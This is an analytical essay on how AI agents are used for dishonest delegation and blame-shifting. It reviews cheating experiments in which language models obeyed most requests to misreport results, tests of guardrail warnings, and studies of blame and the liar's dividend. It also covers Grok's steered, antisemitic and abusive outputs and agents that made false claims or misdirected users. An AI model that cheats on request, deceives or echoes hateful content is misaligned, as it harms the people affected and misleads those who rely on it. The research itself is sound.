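In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research, Zoe Rahwan says that a log containing the prompt "maximize my profit" would not show whether the user had an innocent goal or was asking the machine to cheat. She thinks it is nearly impossible to say definitively whether the resulting behaviour was accidental or deliberate. Earlier drafts and trial runs would be stronger evidence of intent, but the experiments could not produce them because participants gave their instructions only once and could not revise them after seeing the result.

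### Whether the agents obeyed

The researchers then recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions. These human agents could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Even so, they fully complied with only 42 per cent of requests for full cheating, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, whereas GPT-4 complied with 93 per cent.

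Machines still obeyed far more often than human agents when the researchers gave each the instructions written for the other, without saying who the intended reader was. The difference therefore did not come from how people write to machines. The researchers ran the requests for full cheating that people had written for machines through four models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 per cent of them, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent.

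Machines' greater obedience matters even if people ask them for nothing worse than they ask of each other. The people who wrote the instructions in Study 3 reported that about 150 of every 1,000 asked for full cheating. At the rates above, human agents would carry out about 63 of those and GPT-4 about 140. A campaign that replaces its junior staff with an AI agent also loses the people most likely to refuse a bad instruction, and with them the warning their refusal would have given.

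Study 4 repeated the design with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income, with a 35 per cent tax going to the Red Cross. This time the 695 principals asked machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and human agents 85.0 per cent. Human agents complied with 26 per cent of requests to declare nothing, and machines with 61 per cent.

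When asked to hide all the income, human and machine agents both declared the full amount 35 per cent of the time, so at least in this task people were no more likely than machines to insist on full honesty. People were more likely to cheat by less than the principal had asked, declaring part of the income in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the machines.

Machines were much less reliable when the principal wanted only some cheating. In the tax study, they declared all of the income after 61 per cent of such requests, part of it after 30 per cent and none of it after 8 per cent.

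None of the main results isolates intent laundering, in which a person gives a vague instruction and a language model turns it into the misconduct they wanted. Studies 1 and 2 found that a vague interface led people to request more cheating, but the machines were simple programs that the researchers had written to inflate the reports whenever the dial moved. Studies 3 and 4 used real language models, but sorted the instructions by what the principal had intended, regardless of how openly it was expressed. The 85 per cent of people who cheated with the dial and the models' 98 per cent compliance therefore cannot simply be multiplied together.

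### Six attempts to stop the cheating

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding three warnings. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second more specifically described inaccurate reporting of the die roll as dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting "under any circumstances". They placed each warning either in the system prompt or at the end of the principal's instruction, which made six variants.

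In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six guardrail messages. The three newer models mostly kept cheating under five and stopped only when the outright prohibition came at the end of the principal's instruction. Placement also mattered in the tax task, where the prohibition at the end of the instruction again worked best and the specific warning in the system prompt had no detectable effect.

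The most effective warning is also the least practical, because someone who wants to cheat will not add a ban on cheating to their own request. A company that provides agents could add the ban automatically, as the researchers did, but it would have to foresee each kind of misconduct and write a separate ban for each.

Suppose the campaign accused of smearing the charity points to a line in its system prompt that told the agent to be honest. In the die-roll task, a general line like that did not stop most of the cheating by the newer models, so a campaign could include one, still get its smear, and later present the line as proof of good faith. But many careful campaigns would include the same line, and it might restrain an agent told only to "win the arguments" better than one asked directly to cheat. An investigator should give the line more weight if the campaign had tested whether it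 worked.

### From die rolls to public speech

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. People who would lie for 25 cents might not lie if they could be sued, but a campaign also has far more to gain than 25 cents. It is therefore not obvious whether the small stakes made the cheating rates too high or too low. The comparison between interfaces should carry over better than the percentages, because the stakes were the same in every group.

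Participants were also anonymous and no one would confront them afterwards, so the experiments are a good test of deniability in matters of conscience. They are a poor test of how a principal would defend a post to reporters, or of whether observers blame a principal less for using a machine. An audience could make vague instructions more attractive by letting them protect a person's reputation as well as their conscience. It could also discourage people from asking a machine to cheat at all. Cohn and colleagues found that people cheated about three times more when dealing with a machine than with another person, so the presence of someone else seems to matter a good deal.

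Delegating to artificial agents can also encourage cooperation, as the 2022 study found in the collective risk dilemma, where members of a group each decide how much to pay towards avoiding a shared loss. In both Study 3 and Study 4, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future than delegate it, including most of those who had cheated.

Another limit is that the language models date from 2023 and 2024. *Trilemma* (2026) tested newer ones on a different problem, in which an agent had to choose between being honest, keeping something confidential and completing its task. Explicit false claims were made by 4 of 20 agents running on Claude Opus 5, 2 of 20 on GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 of 140 on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Another 66 agents misdirected without making any specific false claim.

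The die-roll task could not have detected that second kind of deception, because a reported number is either true or false. An agent arguing about a charity can mislead without asserting anything, for example by asking why nobody has seen the charity's accounts. The witness in *Bronston* similarly misled his questioner without saying anything false. A campaign whose agent posted that question could deny what the post meant as well as having written it.

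## Experiments on who gets blamed when a go-between acts

Economists and psychologists have also tested whether observers blame principals less for acting through another person or, more recently, through an AI system. In most of their experiments, using a go-between reduced the blame on the principal, but a few had the opposite result.

### Punishing people who delegate

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. One player, the dictator, could give everyone 5 points, or take 9, give 9 to a second player and leave 1 each for the other two. The dictator could also hand this choice to the second player. One of the two remaining players could then spend 1 point to take up to 7 from the others. The researchers treated these deductions as a measure of blame.

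In the main version, with 144 participants, punishers took an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who chose the unfair split personally. If the dictator delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the second player. Dictators seem to have expected this, because 56 per cent of them delegated when somebody could punish them, compared with 17 per cent when nobody could. Delegating also earned dictators more, with an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other participants played the game for ten rounds, punishers did not become harder on dictators who delegated.

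If the second player chose the fair split, punishers took no more from the dictator than from one who had chosen it directly. In another version, with 132 participants, dictators could delegate only to a computerised die that everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. Punishers took 2.98 points from a dictator whose die picked the unfair split and 4.64 from one who chose it directly. The die reduced the punishment by about a third, whereas a human go-between reduced it by about two thirds. How well an AI agent protects a campaign may depend on whether the audience sees it as more like a person or a die.

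Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments by how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair result. Let a be the share of dictators who choose the unfair split, d the share who delegate, and b the share of go-betweens who then choose the unfair split. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair result is a + db. Delegating changes it to b, and the go-between's unfair choice raises it to 1. If b is greater than a + db, the dictator's share of the responsibility is (b − a − db)/(1 − a − db).

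In the main version, 17 per cent of dictators chose the unfair split themselves, 56 per cent delegated, and 40 per cent of go-betweens chose the unfair split. With these figures, the formula gives a delegating dictator only 1 or 2 per cent of the responsibility. Punishers were harsher, taking about a quarter of their deductions from the dictator. If nine in ten go-betweens had chosen the unfair split, the dictator's share of responsibility would have been about 70 per cent. By the same reasoning, a campaign that picks an agent notorious for smears keeps most of the responsibility, provided the audience knows the agent's record. The measure predicted punishment better than rival measures based on outcomes or intentions. It does less well when the dictator delegates to a die, because it treats chance as unable to bear responsibility and so leaves all of it with the dictator.

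Even a go-between who has no choice can reduce the principal's punishment. In Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), a dictator could either share $10 with a poorer player or take money from an intermediary, who then had to share what was left. Observers punished dictators less for taking the full $10 from the intermediary than for keeping it directly, though the poorer player got nothing either way. Each participant played all four roles, including the observer's, over four rounds.

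Delegating only the announcement may deflect less blame than delegating the decision. In *Shifting Blame*, Garofalo and Rott compared decision makers who announced their own decisions with ones who had a spokesperson do it. Recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson. This experiment is the closest of these to a campaign that dictates a smear and has an agent post it. It suggests that a campaign gets more protection from letting the agent decide what to say than from having it post a script.

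### Judging a case alone or beside a direct one

In the first experiment in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) told 150 participants about a drug company that either raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill or sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised it to $15. Participants who read only one version rated how unethically the original company had acted at 6.85 out of 10 when it raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights. Those who read both versions thought the sale was worse. The researchers found the same reversal in experiments about contaminated land (165 participants) and a polluting power plant (69).

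In those experiments the indirect act also did more harm, which could explain the reversal. Paharia and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments in which the price always rose to $9. In one, 518 people in Kentucky each read one of four versions, and in the other, 43 people in Massachusetts rated all four.

| What the original company did | Rating by people who read one version | Rating by people who compared all four |
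|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a company that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold it knowing that the buyer would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired a company to sell it at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

In the last row, the smaller company was only a front, selling the drug under its own name at a price set by contract. People who read only that version still judged the original company less harshly than people who read that it had raised the price itself. The 43 people who compared all four versions were lenient only when they could not tell whether the company had foreseen the increase, a sensible reason for leniency. That is too few people to rule out a small remaining effect, but they rated the other three versions almost identically.

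A voter who reads about a campaign bot's post usually has no other case to compare it with. A reporter could provide one by asking what voters would think if the candidate had posted the same words.

Mentioning a motive also increases blame. In another experiment, with 142 people, some participants were 
asked to consider, before rating the company's conduct, whether it had sold the drug to avoid bad press. They gave it 5.42, where higher ratings mean more blame, compared with 4.40 from people who considered the motive only after rating and 6.36 from people who read that the company had raised the price itself. Considering the motive first therefore restored about half of the blame the company avoided by selling the drug. This gives a rival a reason to ask early, before people accept the campaign's denial, why the campaign gave this job to a bot.

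### AI systems as go-betweens

*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) gives two reasons why people blame whoever carries out a plan: that person has thought about how to achieve the goal, and directly causes the result. An AI agent clearly causes the result, but people are less sure whether it thinks.

In 2020, Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung found that people can shift blame from a person to even a simple text tool. They had people converse in a messaging app, with or without replies suggested by AI. When a conversation went badly, people held their human partner less responsible if the app had suggested replies. Hohenstein and Jung called the AI a "moral crumple zone", a term Madeleine Elish had coined for the opposite case, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a machine's failure. People still chose which replies to send in that app, so the result is only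 weak evidence about an agent that posts on its own.

Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied a more independent system in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. About 160 people in Britain and the United States read one of three stories in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, then rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
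|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money | 50 | 74 |
| Nothing of the kind; the AI chose the goal itself | 49 | 73 |

The user who asked only for money also had an innocent aim, so the fall from 87 to 50 may reflect intent as well as vague wording, and people may have been right to blame that user less. The experiment does not show how they would judge someone who wanted the hacking but took care not to mention it. A fourth story, in which the user privately hopes for the hacking but types only "make money", would separate the effects of wording and intent.

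The last two rows are more surprising. People blamed a user who set an open-ended goal no more than one whose AI came up with the goal itself. In the lawyer's terms, they did not seem to consider the user negligent for leaving the method open. A campaign that told its agent to win the arguments would benefit if jurors judged the same way.

When the order was explicit, the AI did little to shield the user from blame. Earlier research by Cheung and colleagues had found that when one person tells another to do harm, people generally see the one who carries it out as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado's participants instead saw the user who gave the order as the main cause. In a version where the AI gave the order and a human did the hacking, the human got a blame rating of about 87, while the AI in the original story got 47 for obeying the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect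 a human to be able to refuse. If so, a campaign that explicitly orders a smear would avoid more blame by using a junior aide than by using an AI agent.

A user can also receive less blame when more parties are involved. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. This lowered people's ratings of the user, mainly when the user had asked only for money, and hardly affected their ratings of the AI. When they instead described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, even though participants could have given everyone 100. The split did not significantly reduce blame for the user who had ordered the hacking.

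A campaign could exploit this by issuing a statement that names the model, the company that trained it, the software that posted the replies and the consultancy that connected them. Every item might be true, and a careful campaign might give the same list just to explain what went wrong. Investigators would learn more from whether the statement also included the instruction the campaign gave.

People who blame the AI have to shift that blame to someone else if they want anyone to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, which included a data loss and a kidnapping scam that used a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36 per cent assigned some to the AI. The researchers then told everyone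 that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

Some of the AI's share of the blame often moved to the victim or the user. This happened in 27 to 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is calculated. A campaign that both runs the agent and writes its instructions would not benefit if blame moved to the user, but it would if jurors shifted blame to the victim, for instance by deciding that the rival should have published the charity's accounts sooner. But the cases in this study were accidents, and jurors may be slower to fault someone whom a campaign's agent has smeared.

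Researchers disagree about whether people generally blame machines more than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies from 2025. In one, Brailsford and colleagues found that people gave AI systems more of the responsibility in everyday collaboration. In the other, Qiao and colleagues found little difference in healthcare. Carro and Lagnado also cite Joo, who found in 2024 that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. That fits the guess that "the AI wrote it" works best as an excuse on people who think an AI agent has a mind.

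### Claiming that the evidence is fake

On 2 September 2025, a reporter asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. Trump replied that it was "probably AI-generated" and that the windows were sealed. According to the transcript published by Senate Democrats (2025), he added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI", and a moment later, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI".

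News reports quoted different halves of Trump's remark. Smith (2025), in Fortune, used the first line, while an Associated Press story, which AM 920 The Answer ran as *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so*, used the second and described Trump as endorsing the practice. In the full transcript he also complains about how many "phony things" he sees, so the remark could be a joke, a real grievance or both.

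Bennett (2025) reported in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* that a White House official had told TIME hours earlier that the video showed a contractor doing "regular maintenance". Trump may not have known about that statement. Whether an aide had briefed him before he spoke would be better evidence of his intent than the joke is.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by falsely calling real evidence fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark, though in two of the experiments some watched a video instead. The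 researchers then showed everyone except a control group an invented response from the politician. In one version, he said that it was hard to know what was true these days. In another, he blamed his opponents for spreading a false story.

When the scandal was reported in writing, both claims won the politician more support than silence did, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations across the four experiments that made the comparison. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw him call the story false.

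Three of the four video tests found no significant benefit from denial. The exception was the November 2022 test of the attack on opponents, run just after the midterm elections. By then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes, meaning convincing AI-made fake videos, had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent. The politician also called the video a deepfake, which implies that somebody made one, but only had to call the written story false. The data were collected before convincing AI video became cheap and common, so the lack of benefit against video is the finding least likely to hold today.

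Blaming opponents raised support for the politician by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's party and by 0.17 among people from the other party. Many in the second group probably moved only from strong to milder opposition, which may not change any votes.

People did not always need to believe a denial to stay loyal to the politician. In three of the experiments, denials had no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The fifth asked more precisely whether the politician had made the remark, and 44 per cent of the control group believed he had, compared with about 36 per cent of those who saw a denial. Some participants may therefore have doubted the story, while others may simply have accepted the denial as a reason to stay loyal, much like a figleaf.

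Claiming that the story was false raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologizing did. It did not do significantly better than a simple denial that didn't mention misinformation, so the benefit may come more from the denial itself than from fear of fakes in particular. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the gain, which had been small to begin with.

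### What would disprove each denial

Someone who blames AI may be claiming either that it forged the evidence or that it wrote the post. Schiff and colleagues tested only claims that the story was false, so their results do not show how much a campaign gains by blaming its AI agent for a post. An experiment on that excuse, along the lines of Thompson and Busby's work on justifications, should include a group told that a human staffer wrote the post, so that it could test whether blaming a machine works better than blaming an employee.

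To disprove a claim that a screenshot is forged, a reporter needs evidence that the post appeared, such as the platform's records, an archived copy or other people's replies. To show who chose the words, the reporter needs different evidence: the system prompt, its earlier drafts and the agent's logs. Outsiders often have evidence that the post appeared, but the campaign usually holds the prompt, drafts and logs, and can refuse to hand them over. It could also call a leaked log a forgery, unless someone independent had kept a copy.

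A campaign may also switch from one denial to the other, first calling the screenshot fake and then blaming the agent once the platform confirms the post. The first denial could be sincere even though the switch looks like lying, because staff whose agent wrote several hundred replies over a weekend might not recognise one of them. They could have checked by searching the account's history, and the platform's access records might show whether anyone did so before the first denial.

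## Grok's political posts and xAI's explanations

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which also owns the social network X. People on X tag Grok's account with a question, and it replies in public. xAI trained the model, writes the system prompt and runs the account, so it is developer, operator and principal at once. Unlike the campaign in the charity example, xAI has no supplier or consultancy to blame. When Grok's posts have caused trouble, xAI and Musk have variously blamed an employee, old code and Grok's users.

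### Two instructions that somebody wrote

In February 2025, days after xAI released its Grok 3 model, users found that the model's system prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes the explanation that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin gave on X. Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that "Elon was not involved at any point" and that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

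Users could find the line only because xAI let them read the prompt. A company that planned to censor answers about its owner would probably have hidden the line better, which supports Babuschkin's account. But the employee may not have needed an order. A few days earlier, Grok had told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, and Babuschkin had called this a "really terrible and bad failure". Anyone at xAI could see which answers the company disliked, much as McCarthy could guess what Ailes would welcome.

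Removing the line did not bring the old answers back. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted some other control, or Grok may have been finding different web pages by then. When someone called for openness about these other controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

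On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that white farmers there are being killed in an organised campaign. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate. Grok replied about attacks on farms and never mentioned baseball. Musk, who comes from South Africa, often makes similar claims.

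xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted a statement, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, it said, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt that told Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever did it had got around the company's review process. xAI did not say who it was. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

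In both cases, by xAI's own account, somebody wrote an explicit rule to get a particular answer. The message was therefore deliberate, but it is unclear who wanted it. The clumsiness of the May episode suggests that one person acted alone, because a company that wanted to spread the claim quietly would not have put it into replies about baseball. However, a hurried order from above could have been just as clumsy. xAI's login records would show whose account made the change, and that person's messages in the hours before would show whether anyone had asked for it.

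The May incident is harder to excuse than the February one, whoever was responsible, because xAI already knew that one employee acting alone could rewrite the prompt. Yet Babuschkin had said that the system was "working as it should". If the law required only negligence, a plaintiff could begin by citing these facts.

### Sixteen hours in July

Musk complained about Grok for much of June 2025. When Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. He also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. The replies Czopek lists include claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines killed millions.

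On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend, xAI added lines to Grok's prompt telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and not to avoid claims that are "politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated". Users soon complained that Grok had moved to the right. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, had told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

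On 8 July, Grok posted about a troll account that used the name Cindy Steinberg and had insulted children who died in floods in Texas. Grok pointed to the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day, and Grok stopped giving text answers in public that afternoon.

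Musk offered the first explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager "to be manipulated". xAI gave a longer one late on 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code elsewhere in the system had brought back a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired. The update ran for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI said, it ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes, and it traced the behaviour to three lines:

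- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand the tone and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- The last told it to answer "just like a human, keep it engaging".

xAI said that together these had led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its values and to echo any hatred already in a thread.

Much of the record fits this account. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. ends at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, which matches NPR's report of when the text answers stopped. NPR also describes neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok, and a chatbot that copies the tone of a thread would respond badly to them. The account also explains Musk's remark, since users did provoke Grok and the old instructions made it easier to provoke. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. User provocation cannot explain those, but the line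 about offending people might. It is also hard to see what xAI had to gain from the posts. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, Poland said it would report the company to the European Commission, and xAI was about to launch a new model.

Calling the instructions "deprecated" explains only why they should not have been running that night. Someone had still written a line telling Grok not to worry about offending people. Like the "fierce partisan" prompt in the charity example, that line gave the AI a personality without specifying what it should say.

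xAI's list of causes also left out the "politically incorrect" line from the weekend, which closely resembles the first line it did blame. The company had removed that line on 8 July, but the line was in the prompt of the new model, Grok 4, by 11 July, and the version of Grok on X got it back on 15 July. If the ablations had cleared the line, restoring it was reasonable. If xAI never tested it separately, the company was closer to the campaign that reads a smear in a trial run and leaves the prompt alone. The ablation results would show which it was.

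xAI most likely wanted a provocative chatbot and got one far more provocative than it intended. Musk had publicly asked for the general direction, so he and the company had little intent to conceal by speaking through Grok. They needed to disown only how far it had gone.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Within two days users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this at his first attempt. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, after which it answered "Israel". In another user's log, which Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes, one line reads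 "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

Willison thought there was a good chance that xAI had not intended this. The system prompt, which Grok readily repeated, did not mention Musk's opinions, and neither did the instructions for its search tool. The behaviour also varied. In one run that another user reported, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, he got a long comparison of both sides. He guessed that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so turned to Musk's opinions when a question asked for its own.

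On 15 July xAI gave the same explanation and changed the prompt, adding a line that required answers to come from Grok's own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". This explanation is the best supported of those xAI has given, because an outsider with no stake in the matter had already reached it through tests that anyone could repeat. It does not rule out that training rewarded agreement with Musk, which the prompt would not show. Screenshots later reported in Gizmodo's *Grok says Elon Musk is smarter than Einstein* suggest that some deference remained. Grok agreed that population decline brought down the Roman Empire when a user credited the idea to Musk, but disagreed when the user credited it to Bill Gates.

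If Willison is right, some AI agents resemble human aides more than the charity example suggested. An agent that can search the web can find out what its principal thinks, so a principal with a large public record can influence it without writing any instruction. A campaign could tell its agent only to "represent the candidate" and rely on it to find and follow the candidate's old posts about the charity. Investigators would find nothing incriminating in the prompt and would have to look at what the agent had read.

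### What the changing explanations are worth

| Date in 2025 | What xAI or Musk blamed | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| February | An employee who had come from OpenAI | Messages that the employee received before the change |
| 15 May | An unnamed person who bypassed review | The login behind the change, and who else knew |
| 9 July | Users who manipulated a compliant chatbot | The posts that came before each reply |
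| 11 July | Retired instructions that an update revived | The ablation results and the history of the code |
| 15 July | Grok 4's reasoning about who owns it | Training data, and tests on the model without a prompt |

xAI's account of who or what was to blame changed considerably over five months, but that alone proves little, because the events were different and had different causes. xAI gave two explanations only for the antisemitic posts, and those are compatible.

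The direction of the errors is more informative. One bad instruction protected Musk from criticism, another repeated a claim he promotes, and a third told Grok not to mind offending the politically correct. If the errors were random, some of the bad instructions should have pushed Grok away from Musk's opinions. Grok also made embarrassing errors in the other direction, such as recommending the death penalty for Musk, but nobody has traced those to an instruction. Reporters may also be quicker to investigate errors that suit Musk, so the known cases may exaggerate the pattern.

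Even if the pattern is real, it could have arisen without orders. Musk had said publicly what he wanted from Grok, and employees who shared that aim or hoped to please him would tend to make mistakes in the same direction. It is not known whether anyone senior asked for the February or May instruction, and testing Grok cannot show whether they did.

### Measuring the effect of prompt edits

The New York Times tested how xAI's instructions affected Grok's answers. It asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through the API, the connection that software developers use. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the reporters supplied the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates and compared the answers.

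Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, it declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the July prompt that allowed politically incorrect claims, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Grok also described the number of genders as "potentially infinite" on 8 July, but by 11 July it said there were only two.

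According to a passage of the Times article in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by 11 July the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mostly those about the government or the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. xAI also sells businesses a version without the editorial instructions, which gave much more neutral answers.

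Because the reporters varied the prompt, they could separate its effect from that of retraining. Their test is good evidence that a few sentences from xAI changed Grok's politics, but weaker evidence about any single answer. If xAI wanted a more conservative chatbot, a third of the answers moved the wrong way, so even deliberate steering produces unwanted results. The test could not reproduce the retired instructions of 7 July, so it neither supports nor undermines xAI's account of the antisemitic posts.

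Grok's answers sometimes changed within hours of a complaint from Musk. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his own concerns. Because he had announced the change beforehand, Musk could not plausibly deny that he wanted it.

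It is less clear how right-wing all this made Grok. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports a large study in which Americans rated the political bias they perceived in the major models released by late summer 2025, and they rated Grok the most left-wing. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions* describes a 2026 Washington Post test in which Grok gave more right-leaning responses than the other bots tested but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

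### The chatbot quoted as a spokesman

Around the start of 2026, Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, including children, at the request of users on X. In January, news reports quoted Grok's words about the images as if they were a statement from xAI. Unlike a company spokesperson, who has usually checked the facts and has authority to commit the company, a chatbot generates a reply to whatever a user has just asked. Willison found that changing one pronoun in the question can change the answer completely.

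Reporters had treated Grok this way before. In May 2025, after Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, headlines in the Guardian and TechCrunch said that Grok blamed a "programming error". xAI had not said whether those replies were connected with the unauthorised change. Czopek reports that on 8 July Grok called its praise of Hitler "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". Three days later xAI blamed the update to its code and said the model was not at fault, so anyone who had relied on Grok's explanation would have had the wrong cause.

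xAI adds to the confusion by posting its own statements from Grok's account. On the evening of 8 July, the account announced that "we" were "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". NPR attributed this to the official Grok account, while Czopek wrote that Grok had said it. The company's apology of 11 July appeared there too. Soon afterwards the chatbot was using the same account to tell users that "MechaHitler was a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated". A reader cannot easily tell which of these posts a person wrote.

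This arrangement gives xAI deniability whether or not it wanted it. An apology from Grok can satisfy the public, and if it later proves awkward, the company can call it machine output. The company's silence makes this more likely, because reporters on a deadline quote whatever is available. In July, xAI had not answered requests for comment from NPR or PolitiFact, Czopek's publication. A dislike of the press would explain that silence as well as a wish for deniability would. Knowing whether xAI asked anyone to correct a story that treated Grok's words as the company's would reveal more. Not every court will separate the company from the account, since one in Hamburg has issued an injunction against xAI over something Grok posted.

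### Blaming users for the images

Musk's and xAI's statements about the images focused mostly on users. Masnick and Bode of the technology site Techdirt recall that Musk at first joined in, asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and calling the result "perfect". As reports about children mounted, he wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences". In mid-January xAI said it had restricted image editing and blocked images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users warned that the subjects had not consented.

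In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that the company was also facing lawsuits at the time arguing that xAI itself was responsible.

Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, brought one of those suits over sexualised images that users had made of her with Grok. The company, by then called SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October. It argued, among other things, that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Asato replied that the company admits it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details" and published the results from an account it controls.

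Blaming users is more convincing here than it was for the political posts. Somebody who asks for an abusive image of a real woman wants that image, whereas the man who asked about a pitcher's pay did not want a reply about South Africa. But xAI may still be responsible, because it decides which requests Grok will carry out. If Asato is right about the rewriting, comparing what users typed with what the image generator received would show how much of the content came from xAI.

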